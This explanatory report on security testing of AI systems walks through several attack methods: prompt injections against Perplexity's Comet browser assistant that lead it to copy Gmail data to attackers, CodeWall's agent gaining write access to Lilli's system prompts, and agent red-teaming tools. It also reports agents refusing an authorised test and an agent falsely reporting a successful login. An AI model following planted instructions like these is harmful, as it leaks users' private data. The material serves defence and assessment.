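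In the remaining technique, the testers forged a message from the user. Their first page contained a note, supposedly written by the user, saying that the user had chosen the wrong page and that the assistant could share personal information with another site. The second page then used that permission to obtain the email. Trail of Bits compares this to privilege escalation, in which an attacker uses limited access to gain more. The underlying mistake was letting text in the conversation grant a permission. If the permission had been a browser setting that only the user could change, the forged message would not have affected it.

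### The five recommendations

Trail of Bits drew five recommendations from the work for companies that build AI into their products:

1. **Model the threats from day one.** Designers would see, before they had built anything, that text from any website could reach an agent that holds the user's logins.
2. **Separate system instructions, user input and outside content.** Each needs its own level of trust and its own checks. This is aimed at the forged system and user messages.
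3. **Test regularly with a library of prompt injections.** The library should include attacks with several steps. Testing blocks nothing by itself, but it can catch an update that reopens an old hole.
4. **Give the agent only the permissions it needs.** If the assistant can't open Gmail while it summarises a page, no wording on that page can make it leak the user's email.
5. **Treat text that reaches the model like any other untrusted input.** Validation and cleaning can remove some hidden or known attacks, and monitoring may reveal others.

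Limiting permissions is the most dependable of these measures because, as David C explained, the others only make an attack less likely to succeed. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) adds that even a small failure rate is too high for an agent with access to email or banking.

People want a browser agent to handle their email, so Trail of Bits' January 2026 article proposes a compromise based on the same-origin policy, the long-standing browser rule that stops one website from reading another's data. An agent that had read content from one site could send requests only to that site, and an agent that had read content from several could send none. If the rule covered redirects, it would have stopped an assistant that had read the attacker's page from going on to Gmail. It would also have stopped the assistant from comparing prices at two shops. The firm says the idea needs more research, and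 many users would not accept it until problems like this were solved.

### Perplexity's response

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says in Trail of Bits' account that the work "helped us identify and close these gaps before launch". He adds that Trail of Bits' threat modelling framework now informs Perplexity's continuing tests. Trail of Bits refers readers to Perplexity's blog post and research paper for details of how Perplexity addressed the findings.

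The research paper is probably *BrowseSafe*, which recommends several layers of defence, some in the model and some in the design of the software around it. Perplexity published it in November 2025, together with a set of test pages and a program that scans web pages for prompt injections. Perplexity put the scanner's detection rate at 91%, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*. But Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) report scores in *BrowseSafe-Bench* that correspond to catching about 84% of the attacks and passing about 98% of the clean pages, and 91% is the average of the two.

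eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* reported that Lasso, another security company, got 36% of its attacks past the scanner within hours using standard techniques. The two miss rates come from different sets of attacks, so they don't contradict each other. Comet uses the scanner, but an attack that gets past it may still be stopped by Comet's other defences.

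By October 2026, researchers from Perplexity and two universities had collected 32,187 injections from live websites that a browser agent had visited over the previous year (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *BrowseSafe++*). Fake verification requests, which Trail of Bits had used in a test, were common enough on these sites to get their own category. The researchers' new text scanner wrongly flagged between 1.35% and 7.4% of clean pages, depending on the format in which it read them. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged around 20% when given the same job.

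The team also built a program that revises a failed injection using the agent's response and tries again. Some injections that originally worked on only a few percent of tasks succeeded on up to 95% after revision, and the average success rate across the agents tested was 79%. The agents ran in a sandbox with invented private data, so those rates may not apply to Comet in everyday use. But they are a strong argument against relying on a list of attacks, including the library that Trail of Bits recommends, unless someone keeps adapting it to the current product.

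### What others found after the launch

Sixteen days after the launch, Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported a serious flaw in Comet. Chaikin and Sahib describe in *Agentic Browser Security* how they hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked for a summary of the page, the assistant found the user's email address in their Perplexity account and requested a one-time login code. It then read the code in Gmail and posted the address and code as a reply to the comment. An attacker could use both to take over the Perplexity account.

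As in Trail of Bits' exploits, a request for a summary triggered the attack, and the assistant took private data from Gmail. But this attacker only needed to be able to post a comment on the page, not control it.

Other reports followed. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes another flaw. LayerX's *Is Perplexity Comet Safe?* describes an attack that needed only a link, and the company, which sells browser security, later published another attack called BioShocking. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, describes its attacks in Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* and in *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*. All three companies stand to gain from alarming findings about Comet, though they also published working demonstrations.

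| Reported to Perplexity | Found by | Way in | What the attacker could reach | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 July 2025 | Chaikin and Sahib | Hidden text in a Reddit comment | Gmail and the user's Perplexity account | Several fixes, still incomplete after publication |
| 27–28 August 2025 | LayerX | A crafted link | Emails and meeting details the assistant had handled | Perplexity marked it "not applicable" |
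| 1 October 2025 | Chaikin and Sahib | Text in a screenshot, too faint for people to notice | The assistant's browser tools | Brave's timeline lists no fix |
| 20 October 2025 | LayerX | A puzzle that leads to a logged-in site | Login credentials in a GitHub repository | LayerX lists it as "Closed / ignored" |
| 22 October 2025 | Zenity | A calendar invitation | Files on the user's computer | Perplexity blocked access, and Zenity bypassed the block twice |
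| 3 November 2025 | Zenity Labs | A calendar invitation | The user's 1Password vault | New safeguards in February 2026 |

Perplexity did not always recognise the problem at first. It told LayerX that the link attack had "no security impact", according to CyberInsider's *Comet AI browser vulnerable to full data exfiltration via malicious URLs*. Perplexity later reassessed a flaw found by another security company, ActiveFence, and raised its classification, according to an update to ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025).

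LayerX's BioShocking attack is the closest match to the April exploits. In both, a hostile page gives the assistant a task, one address redirects to a site where the user is logged in, and the assistant passes on what it finds there. Trail of Bits used a security check or a page in pieces as the pretext, while LayerX used a game in which wrong answers win. Six months after the audit, an untrusted page could still get Comet to open a private account and copy out the contents. This looks like an unrepaired weakness, even if Perplexity had blocked the original exploits. BioShocking also worked on the five other AI products LayerX tried.

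The first flaw Brave reported was probably another case of the same weakness. The attacks through links, screenshots and calendar invitations also relied on the assistant acting on an outsider's text, though Trail of Bits doesn't mention testing those routes. Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven agentic browsers in early 2026 and found that Comet and three others met the conditions for one website to steal another's data, but they carried out the theft only on ChatGPT Atlas.

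The April 2025 audit could hardly have covered the danger to 1Password, a password manager, because the integration didn't yet exist. Perplexity announced its partnership with 1Password five months later, in September. In the set-up that Zenity Labs tested, the 1Password browser extension could stay unlocked for up to eight hours and log the user in to the vault automatically. Trail of Bits expects clients to update the threat model themselves after changes such as this integration, and in *Continuous TRAIL* (2025) it tells them to decide which parts of its report to maintain. A new connection to a password vault is an obvious reason to update the model and test again.

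Ofonagoro (2026), in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, reports a different kind of attack, called BragJack, in which malicious browser extensions could manipulate the agents in Comet, Chrome, Edge and other products. A test that used only hostile web pages wouldn't find this attack, because it comes through an extension in the user's own browser.

Perplexity's February 2026 safeguards came closer to what Trail of Bits had recommended. The company improved its injection detection, made the assistant stricter about asking for confirmation, and let users block the assistant from chosen sites. Zenity Labs considers the site block the strongest of these, because it works regardless of what the attacker writes, and says it would have prevented the whole 1Password attack. But users had to set it up for each site themselves, so most people who don't know about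 the risk will presumably leave it off.

Perplexity barred the assistant from local files, but Zenity reached them through a different form of address. VPN Central's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser* dates that bypass to 27 January 2026 and the next patch to 11 February. Zenity later got around the block again by changing the end of the address. It argues that each patch closed the disclosed route but did not change the underlying behaviour.

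The same thing may have happened after the April audit. Polley's statement that Perplexity closed the gaps before launch could be true of the five exploits even if the wider weakness remained. A later update may also have undone a good repair, or the repair may never have fully worked. Trail of Bits reports no retest, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

The firm also leaves out the price, the number of testers and the hours they spent. It doesn't say which version of Comet they tested, whether they could see the source code or the system prompt, or which features were out of scope. It gives no success rates, saying only that the assistant would "often" follow certain instructions. Without those details, another buyer can't estimate what a similar test would cost or how hard the testers had to work to make their attacks succeed.

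A retest would have been the most useful addition. The day after Perplexity first repaired the flaw that Brave had reported, Brave tried the attack again and found the repair incomplete. A company that commissions a test can require a retest in the contract, using new wordings as well as the original exploits.

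## The break-in at McKinsey's Lilli, and testing carried out by AI agents

On 28 February 2026, an AI agent from the security start-up CodeWall broke into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the management consultancy McKinsey. McKinsey had not hired CodeWall, whereas Perplexity had hired the people who attacked Comet before its launch.

McKinsey launched the platform, called Lilli, in 2023. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, more than 43,000 employees can use it to chat with an AI model, analyse documents and search the firm's research, and they send it over 500,000 prompts a month. CodeWall wants to sell continuous attacks of this kind, and its post ends by inviting customers to get in touch. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, said he was its only employee, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*. He told The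 Stack, a technology news site, that the break-in took two hours and $20 of tokens.

### How the agent got in

Software like Lilli receives requests at addresses called endpoints, which handle tasks such as returning a document or saving a search. Most endpoints should authenticate callers, or check who they are, before doing anything. CodeWall gave its agent a domain name but no login. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no authentication.

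One of these 22 wrote users' searches to Lilli's database. Each search arrived as a set of named fields. McKinsey's developers had protected the fields' values with parameterised queries, the standard defence against SQL injection. But the software copied the field names straight into the database command, so anyone who changed a name could change the command. Parameterised queries don't work for field names, which developers have to check against a fixed list instead. The agent noticed its own field names in the database's error messages and sent 15 variations, learning a little more about the command from each error, until real records came back. It also read individual employees' search histories through a second flaw, which let callers see other people's records.

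Like the FFmpeg flaw that Microsoft's team found, neither of these involves a language model. But Price says that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration testers overlooked the injection for more than two years, and that ZAP, a widely used free scanner, failed to find it when CodeWall tried. That would not be surprising, since Kiledjian (2026) points out in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up* that most testing tools concentrate on the values in a request and ignore the field names.

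Kiledjian, a security analyst who had no part in the test, considers the route credible but is less sure about the speed. Extracting data through a blind injection is usually slow, and he thinks CodeWall published too little detail to support its claim of full read and write access within two hours. CodeWall also doesn't say how many other companies its agent tried and failed to break into, so the case doesn't show how often the agent succeeds.

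### What the agent could reach and what it took

CodeWall's figures are very large, but most of them describe data that the agent could have reached.

| Data | CodeWall's figure | What is known about access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat messages | 46.5 million, in plain text | Reachable; CodeWall doesn't say how many the agent read |
| Files | 728,000 | The agent obtained a list of names; a person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the files were elsewhere and "never at risk" |
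| User accounts | 57,000 | The agent retrieved at least one employee's identifier |
| AI assistants and workspaces | 384,000 and 94,000 | Reachable |
| Passages of McKinsey documents, stored for retrieval | 3.68 million | Reachable, along with the files' storage locations |
| System prompts and model settings | 95 configurations for 12 types of model | CodeWall describes what they reveal, so the agent presumably read some |
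| Employees' search histories | No figure | CodeWall says the agent read some |

Kiledjian criticises CodeWall for blurring the differences between what the agent could have reached, what it opened and what it copied out. Anyone with access to a database can count its records without reading them, and CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof showing whether it read the records or only counted them. CodeWall says it limited access to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw and its impact. Nobody has published evidence that the agent copied data in bulk.

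McKinsey replied on 11 March in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026). It said that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found "no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by CodeWall or any other unauthorised party. This is compatible with most of CodeWall's account, because millions of messages can be exposed without anyone reading them. The search histories are harder to reconcile with McKinsey's finding, because CodeWall says they revealed what people were working on, and consultants mostly work for clients. McKinsey's statement doesn't mention employees' data or describe the logs available to the investigators.

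CodeWall and McKinsey largely agree about the repair. CodeWall emailed McKinsey's security team on 1 March. The next day McKinsey's head of information security asked for detailed evidence. The same day, the company closed the unauthenticated endpoints, took a development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation. McKinsey says it fixed the problem within hours of confirming it. CodeWall published its post on 9 March.

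### Why write access to the system prompts mattered

The database the agent broke into also held Lilli's system prompts, the instructions for how its models should answer, which sources they should cite and what they should refuse. According to CodeWall, the injection allowed writing as well as reading, so an attacker could have replaced those instructions with a single request. CodeWall doesn't claim to have changed any of them.

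Someone who rewrites a system prompt can influence the advice that thousands of consultants receive afterwards, which someone who only copies a database cannot do. The attacker might instruct Lilli to skew a financial model slightly, or to insert confidential details into text that a consultant will paste into a client's document. The attacker could also remove the rules that stop Lilli from following instructions planted in a file. If the write access also covered the 3.68 million stored passages, an attacker could have falsified the research that Lilli cites without changing the prompts.

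CodeWall says that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian calls this too absolute, because a company that logs database changes or keeps versions of its prompts might well notice the modification. He agrees, though, that the danger is real and that many organisations have not planned for it. *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026) reports a similar view of the whole incident from Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications. Promptfoo considered it a conventional security failure that reached further than usual because prompts, documents, settings and user histories shared one back end.

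The remedies are conventional too. The retailer with an agent in its customer-service mailbox could keep the system prompt with its program code, where a colleague reviews every change. If the prompt has to be in a database, the account that saves customers' searches should have no permission to alter it. The retailer could also regularly compare the live prompt with the approved version, with an automatic alert if they differ. An ordinary penetration tester can test all of this if the client thinks to list the prompt store among the things to protect.

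### Permission to test

CodeWall relied on McKinsey's public vulnerability disclosure policy rather than a contract. The policy, published through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, tells outside researchers how they may look for flaws and report them. Price told The Stack that in CodeWall's view the policy "counts as explicit authorization to test within their guidelines". After its agent had been inside the database, CodeWall reported the flaw and asked for safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against a researcher who acted in good faith.

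Disclosure policies give researchers permission, but each has its own limits. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* leave it to each company to publish the scope of the research its programme allows. Kiledjian found no confirmation from CodeWall or in independent reporting that McKinsey's policy covered the live Lilli system. He argues that a disclosure policy isn't blanket permission to go through a production database.

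The US government's Millennium Challenge Corporation, for example, has strict terms. Its policy lists the web domains that researchers may test and excludes everything else. Researchers who come across nonpublic data must stop testing, notify the agency at once and, after reporting the flaw, delete any copies they hold. An agent working under those rules would have had to stop at the first employee identifier. CodeWall told the Financial Times that its agent stopped trying to access files and reported the problems once it discovered them. But according to CodeWall's own post, the agent went on to establish the scale of the exposure and read search histories.

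Price says that McKinsey's staff were "very amenable", corrected a draft of the post and agreed the publication date. If so, McKinsey cooperated willingly after the event, which weakens Kiledjian's complaint that nine days was too little time before publication. Price's account doesn't establish whether CodeWall had permission on 28 February.

CodeWall also advertises that its agent suggested McKinsey as a target by itself. But according to The Stack's interview, Price had asked a model to find high-profile organisations that had public disclosure guidelines and met a few other criteria, and CodeWall writes that "we decided" to aim the agent at McKinsey. A person therefore set the criteria and made the decision, and should answer for it. Automated target selection is worrying mainly because of its scale, since a program that misreads a policy could test hundreds of companies without permission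 overnight, whereas a researcher who made the same mistake would test one.

### Agents against human testers

The best controlled evidence on agents as testers comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which compared ten professionals with a set of AI agents. Most of the researchers were at Stanford, and others were at Carnegie Mellon and Gray Swan AI, a security company. The professionals and agents attacked a large university's computer science network, with its owners' consent, from the same kind of virtual machine. The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours' work.

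They also built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises, sets tasks for as many sub-agents as it needs and keeps notes so that it can work for many hours. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The researchers ran two versions of ARTEMIS, one using only GPT-5 and the other a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

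A tester's score was the sum, over all the flaws found, of a technical complexity score and a severity weight. The weight rose from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. Complexity combined the difficulty of detecting the flaw (*D*) with the difficulty of exploiting it (*E*):

complexity = *D* + *E* if the tester exploited the flaw, or *D* − 0.2*E* if the tester only verified it.

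If both difficulties were 5, a tester would earn 10 points for exploiting the flaw but 4 for showing that it existed. This scoring favours technical skill more than an ordinary penetration test would, because clients usually want to hear about the easy ways in first.

| Place of 15 | Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
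| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent (a research agent), Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS's second place doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. The mixed version also comes second on severity alone, and third on the number of valid findings. Three other agents scored nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled while still surveying the network.

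False positives were the agents' clearest weakness. Two of the professionals' 71 submissions were invalid, compared with seven of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS. In one case the server replied "200 OK", the standard code for a successful request, so ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password. The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once. A client's staff have to investigate every such report, but the scoring formula doesn't deduct points for that work.

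Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS, which worked without a screen, had trouble operating the page, reported some minor configuration mistakes and moved on. Modern browsers refused to connect to an old server because its encryption was outdated. The professionals gave up on it, but both versions of ARTEMIS connected from the command line and broke in. ARTEMIS could also send a sub-agent after each promising lead while it continued elsewhere, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

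The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. It found all four at least once, though some only with detailed hints. The researchers concluded that it had more trouble recognising a weakness than exploiting one. A client using such an agent might therefore get better results by supplying a threat model, as Trail of Bits did for its own testers.

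Lin and colleagues put the cost at $18 an hour for an agent and $60 for a professional penetration tester. The $18 agent came seventh, and almost half its findings were invalid. The agent that came second cost $59 an hour, about as much as the professional. But the $60 is based on an average salary, and a consultancy charges its clients more than that. The ten hours that counted cost about $590 with the better agent, while each human participant received $2,000. These figures exclude the cost of supervising the agents. A member of the research team watched every run and could end it by killing the program, shutting down the machine or cutting its network connection, and the university's IT staff also watched. They saw no agent leave the agreed scope.

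This university also relied on its disclosure policy, which gave the participants legal protection and banned destructive actions. Unlike at McKinsey, the IT department knew about the test and had agreed which subnets were in scope. It also approved actions that its defences would normally have blocked, so the study can't show whether the agents would have escaped detection. Ten hours is short for a penetration test, which usually takes a week or two, and the researchers had too few participants for reliable statistics. They were also testing a tool they had built themselves. The target was an ordinary network, so the result is weak evidence of how well an agent would attack a chatbot or an email assistant.

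### What newer models have changed

All the models in the study date from 2025 and are now well behind the best. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company at first limited the preview to about 50 organisations. TechTarget's *Cisco agentic AI security push faces enterprise trust gap* reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in widely used software in the first month. Anthropic added 150 partners in June. Cisco, the network equipment and security company, had early access to both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Cisco's *Shields up*, a guide to defending against AI-enabled attacks, says that experience with the two models changed what the company expects of attackers and how it defends itself.

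An agent built on a current model would very probably beat ARTEMIS's score. It may also have less trouble with web pages, since Lin and colleagues expected that models able to operate a screen would remove many of the problems they saw. But a client can't infer from a count of flaws in published software what proportion of an agent's reports will be false, or how the agent will behave on a live network, where a careless scan can interrupt a service.

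Benchmark scores don't settle how well an AI agent will test a live system. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6% and the simpler CyAgent with the same model solved 45.9%, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. The software around the model mattered much more on the university's network, where ARTEMIS scored more than twice as much as CyAgent. *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) introduced an open benchmark from Cisco on 2 December that covers analysis, exploitation, defence and repair. A buyer who sees a high score on any benchmark should still ask for results from live systems.

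The software running a model also affected whether it would carry out the attack. Claude Code refused the task, but ARTEMIS had no refusals when it used the same underlying model. A model's refusals are therefore a weak safeguard against misuse, and a company that offers a much stronger model for attacks has to control who uses it and which systems they target.

### Cisco's plan to use Claude Mythos

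On 9 November 2026 Cisco announced that it would add Claude Mythos to AI Defense, a product it launched in 2025 to protect companies' AI systems. The service uses one AI system to attack another, so it counts as AI red teaming in a way that the university study didn't.

*Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) describes two kinds of test that AI Defense already offers. The standard test runs thousands of known attacks in minutes, including prompt injections and jailbreaks, and maps the results to the OWASP and MITRE lists. For an adaptive test, the customer describes in plain language what should not happen. The retailer might write that the agent must never give one customer another customer's address. The software then examines the agent, designs attacks for it, and revises them based on the agent's replies. Mythos will help plan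 these attacks and write the messages that carry them out.

Customers will not be able to talk to Mythos directly. A person sets the objective, and attacks are limited to targets the customer has registered and has permission to test. Le Monde Informatique's *Cisco et IBM vont intégrer Mythos à leurs outils de cybersécurité* (2026) reports that AI Defense will tie each operation to a named user and record every action, and that sessions will have a time limit and stop on request. DJ Sampath, who runs Cisco's AI software group, told Narcisi (2026), in *Cisco Puts Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming*, that Cisco runs the model in a sandbox and controls what it can access and how it starts sub-agents.

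These limits address most of the doubts about the Lilli case, where CodeWall chose a target from a public policy and boasted that it had no human in the loop. They depend on the register of targets being right, and Cisco has not explained how it will check that a customer may attack what it registers. This matters for the retailer, which owns its agent but rents the model, and whose parcel-lookup tool may send requests to a courier's computers. A multi-step attack could reach systems whose owners never agreed to it, or issue real refunds. The retailer should therefore have the test run on a copy of the agent with invented customers and dummy tools, and get its suppliers' consent for anything that can't be copied.

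Only a small group can use the service so far. Cisco says it is "coming soon" for selected enterprises and will later be open to qualified customers, but the dates, scope and regions may change. Sampath says that AI Defense as a whole has 400 to 500 customers, and that he knows of no other red teaming service with such a powerful model. EconoTimes' *Cisco and IBM Plan Distinct Cybersecurity Uses for Claude Mythos* (2026) notes that the announcement included no performance measurements or customer cases. Buyers most need the false-positive rate, given ARTEMIS's results. Cisco also sells the guardrails that AI Defense can set up after a test, so it has a reason to prefer findings that a guardrail can address.

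Sampath also wants Cisco's partners, the firms that resell and manage its products, to use Mythos on every client that is introducing agents. The named operator could then be someone at a partner firm whom the client has never met. Before the first session, the client should approve the list of targets in writing, find out who will see the logs, and make sure its own staff can stop the test.

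## Risk assessments sold by CrowdStrike and KPMG

A customer of Cisco's AI Defense has to register an agent before the service can attack it, so someone at the customer's company has to know the agent exists. That can be hard, because an employee can install a coding assistant without asking anyone, and a supplier can add an AI feature to approved software in a routine update. Security teams call AI they haven't approved "shadow AI".

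CrowdStrike, a US security company, sells an assessment that begins by searching for AI systems the client may not know about. KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting firms, sells a closer examination of AI systems the client already knows about. Both firms describe their methods publicly, but neither provides a report from a real client or figures on how clients fared afterwards.

### How CrowdStrike finds and judges a client's AI

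CrowdStrike launched its AI Systems Security Assessment in August 2025 (CrowdStrike, 2025). The company's consultants look for models, assistants and agents using Falcon, its main product, a family of tools that collect telemetry from laptops, servers, cloud accounts and online office software. They then check how each one is configured, who can use it and what it connects to. They also test models with in-house software that imitates attackers. *Securing AI Systems*, a 2026 CrowdStrike white paper, calls this software LLM Arena and says the tests cover prompt injection and configuration.

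The client receives a summary report with technical findings and ranked recommendations. CrowdStrike also runs workshops in which the client's staff agree on safeguards and who is responsible for them. CrowdStrike says clients can buy the assessment on its own or through a retainer that also covers its other services.

CrowdStrike doesn't publish a list of what a client must supply, but the method requires a lot of access. A company that already uses Falcon has much of that access in place, while others would presumably have to connect their systems first. The client also needs to involve people who know what each agent is for, because telemetry may show that an agent reads a mailbox but not whether that access is justified.

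The newer Shadow AI Visibility Service, which covers only the search, also collects prompts and the models' replies. These can contain source code, passwords or customers' details. A client should agree in advance on what the consultants may read and when they will delete it.

The best evidence for CrowdStrike's search for AI agents comes from two clients. One had counted 150 agents, but CrowdStrike found more than 500. The other had approved none but had more than 70. CrowdStrike says its consultants have yet to meet an organisation with an accurate inventory. It seems clear that the search finds agents companies have missed, though companies that suspect a problem are more likely to pay for a search.

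The counts are weaker evidence of danger. CrowdStrike doesn't explain what it counted as an agent, so a forgotten experiment and a program that can issue refunds may each count as one. It doesn't report how many of the extra agents had access to anything sensitive. It also can't know how many agents its tools missed unless somebody repeats the search by another method. The white paper gives a more worrying example, which involves a known system. A healthcare organisation with over 100,000 employees launched an assistant without fully checking and restricting its access to patients' health information.

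The assessment includes attacks on "select internally developed AI applications", so the retailer with an agent in its customer-service mailbox should have that agent named in the contract. CrowdStrike sells hands-on attacks by specialists separately, as AI Red Team Services.

CrowdStrike doesn't advertise a price or duration. Max Technologies, one of its partners, advertises a smaller review, the *Agentic AI Security Risk Review*, which takes one to two weeks and starts at $6,000. The client gets an inventory of its agents, a map of the tools each one can use and a plan for monitoring them.

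### What KPMG examines and how it scores the result

KPMG (2026) bases its AI security testing on MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP list for LLMs. Consultants first trace where the AI system sits in the architecture and what it connects to. For the retailer, this should reveal whether the agent's database account can read every customer's orders. An automated scan then lists the application's third-party software components, and consultants read the code line by line for security and logic flaws. A careful code review might have caught the unchecked field names in McKinsey's Lilli.

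KPMG also helps the client define and score different kinds of prompt injection and the decisions the model makes. The remaining part is AI red teaming, which KPMG describes as manual penetration testing made more efficient. The retailer would have to provide its network diagrams, source code, test accounts and permission to attack.

The scoring is the most unusual part of the offer. KPMG's *When trust in AI matters, system cards keep score* (2025) illustrates such scores with a sample scorecard for a product called ExampleChat. The scorecard has ten categories, which KPMG calls pillars. ExampleChat scores 98 out of 100 for security and 88 overall, and KPMG rates both "Very High".

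The overall score appears to be a plain average of nine pillars:

(98 + 75 + 97 + 100 + 100 + 100 + 75 + 95 + 50) ÷ 9 = 87.8.

The missing pillar is data integrity, which the assessors couldn't test because they had no access to the data behind the outside suppliers' models. Leaving it out has the same effect as assuming it would have scored 88. Counting it as zero would have lowered the total to 79 and moved ExampleChat out of the top band. Zero is too harsh for something nobody has tested, but with either method, a single total doesn't show that data integrity went untested.

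The security score has a similar weakness. It covers nine attributes, and eight are rated "Very High". The ninth, the ability to detect backdoors, is rated "Low", with a note that the assessors couldn't test it and that the product had no mechanism for it. If all nine counted equally, the score could not exceed about 94, even with full marks for the other eight. For a weighted average to reach 98, backdoor detection must count for no more than about 5% of the total. KPMG doesn't explain why it should count for so little.

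ExampleChat is an illustration, and KPMG may give paying clients much more detail. Clients should insist on it, because "Very High" protection against prompt injection could mean that ten attacks failed or ten thousand.

KPMG includes this work in a subscription. According to KPMG's *Managed Security Testing*, clients pay by the volume of testing and get weekly updates, monthly question sessions and quarterly reviews that compare them with their peers. A subscription suits an agent whose model and prompts keep changing, but weekly updates don't mean that KPMG tests the agent every week. KPMG describes the AI part of the subscription more narrowly, as a search for flaws in authentication, authorisation and configuration, so a client that wants the code review and the prompt injection tests should have both written into the contract.

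The table compares the offers. Neither firm publishes its requirements, so the row on what the client provides is inferred from each firm's methods.

| | CrowdStrike's assessment | KPMG's testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | A search for AI across the whole company | AI systems the client submits |
| What the client provides | Telemetry, access to cloud accounts and online software, staff for workshops | Diagrams, source code, test accounts |
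| Attacks on the AI | In-house test software; attacks on selected in-house applications | Scored prompt injections and manual penetration tests |
| What the client receives | Inventory findings, summary report, ranked recommendations | Ranked findings, scores, regular reviews |
| Terms | Single purchase or retainer | Subscription priced by volume |
| Left unproved | How much AI the search misses | How a score relates to an attacker's chance of success |

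Some competitors publish results, but not in a form that buyers can use. *Expert Services for the World’s Most Advanced AI Systems*, from the AI security company HiddenLayer, advertises an 80% reduction in critical vulnerabilities across customers' models within six months. HiddenLayer doesn't explain how it counted the vulnerabilities. If it counted only those on a list, the number would fall as customers fixed them, even if attackers could still find others. The company also reports that all its customers felt more confident about their AI risk governance afterwards, but a poor assessment could have the same effect.

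### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

Assessors usually organise this work around published frameworks, such as the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) that NIST released in January 2023. It has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. For the retailer, Govern would mean making a named manager responsible for the mailbox agent. Under Map, staff would record what the agent does, whose data it handles and who could be harmed if it failed. Measure covers testing, including security tests, and Manage covers deciding which risks to treat first and checking that the treatment worked.

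The framework helps an assessor avoid leaving out whole areas, such as who can switch the agent off. It doesn't set a pass mark, so two assessors could follow it faithfully and disagree about whether a 1% success rate for an injection is acceptable.

KPMG's *Securing AI* (2025) sets out steps for applying such frameworks. The client lists its AI systems and gives each a risk tier based on its importance to the business, the sensitivity of its data and its exposure. It then maps the risks to the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act, and chooses controls. Higher-tier systems get deeper and more frequent tests, and every system needs an independent review and a formal sign-off before it goes live. KPMG advises clients to do this within their existing security processes. That seems wise, since a separate AI committee could easily approve an agent without anyone checking its database permissions.

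ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation manages its AI. The organisation must assess its AI risks, decide how to treat them, consider how its systems affect people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. Unlike the AI RMF, the standard contains requirements that an outside auditor can certify an organisation against.

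The auditor examines the routines and a sample of the records. The audit doesn't require anyone to send the retailer's agent a malicious email. The retailer also chooses which activities the certificate covers and sets its own criteria for an acceptable risk. It could know that the agent can send customers' addresses to outsiders, record the risk, have a manager accept it and still keep the certificate. The supplier might also replace the model the week after the audit.

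Certification still has some value. Some organisations described in Ren and colleagues' Chinese interviews ignored serious findings or told the testers to stop. A working management system should make that harder, because it requires each finding to have an owner and a recorded decision. But a buyer who wants to know whether an agent is secure has to ask for that agent's test results.

KPMG's brochure for its AI testing carries an "ISO 42001 Certified" mark. A certificate covers the organisation that earned it, so the mark presumably refers to how KPMG manages its own AI. It doesn't cover the systems KPMG tests or show how skilled its testers are.

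### What the EU AI Act asks on cybersecurity

The EU AI Act sets requirements for individual systems, mainly those it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must also resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting a weakness. Where appropriate, the provider (usually the company that develops the system) needs measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks specific to AI. These include tampering with training data or ready-made components, inputs designed to make the model fail, and attempts to extract confidential information.

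"Appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways, and the Article sets no maximum success rate for attacks. An assessor can help a provider document its reasons and tests, but can't guarantee that a regulator will accept them.

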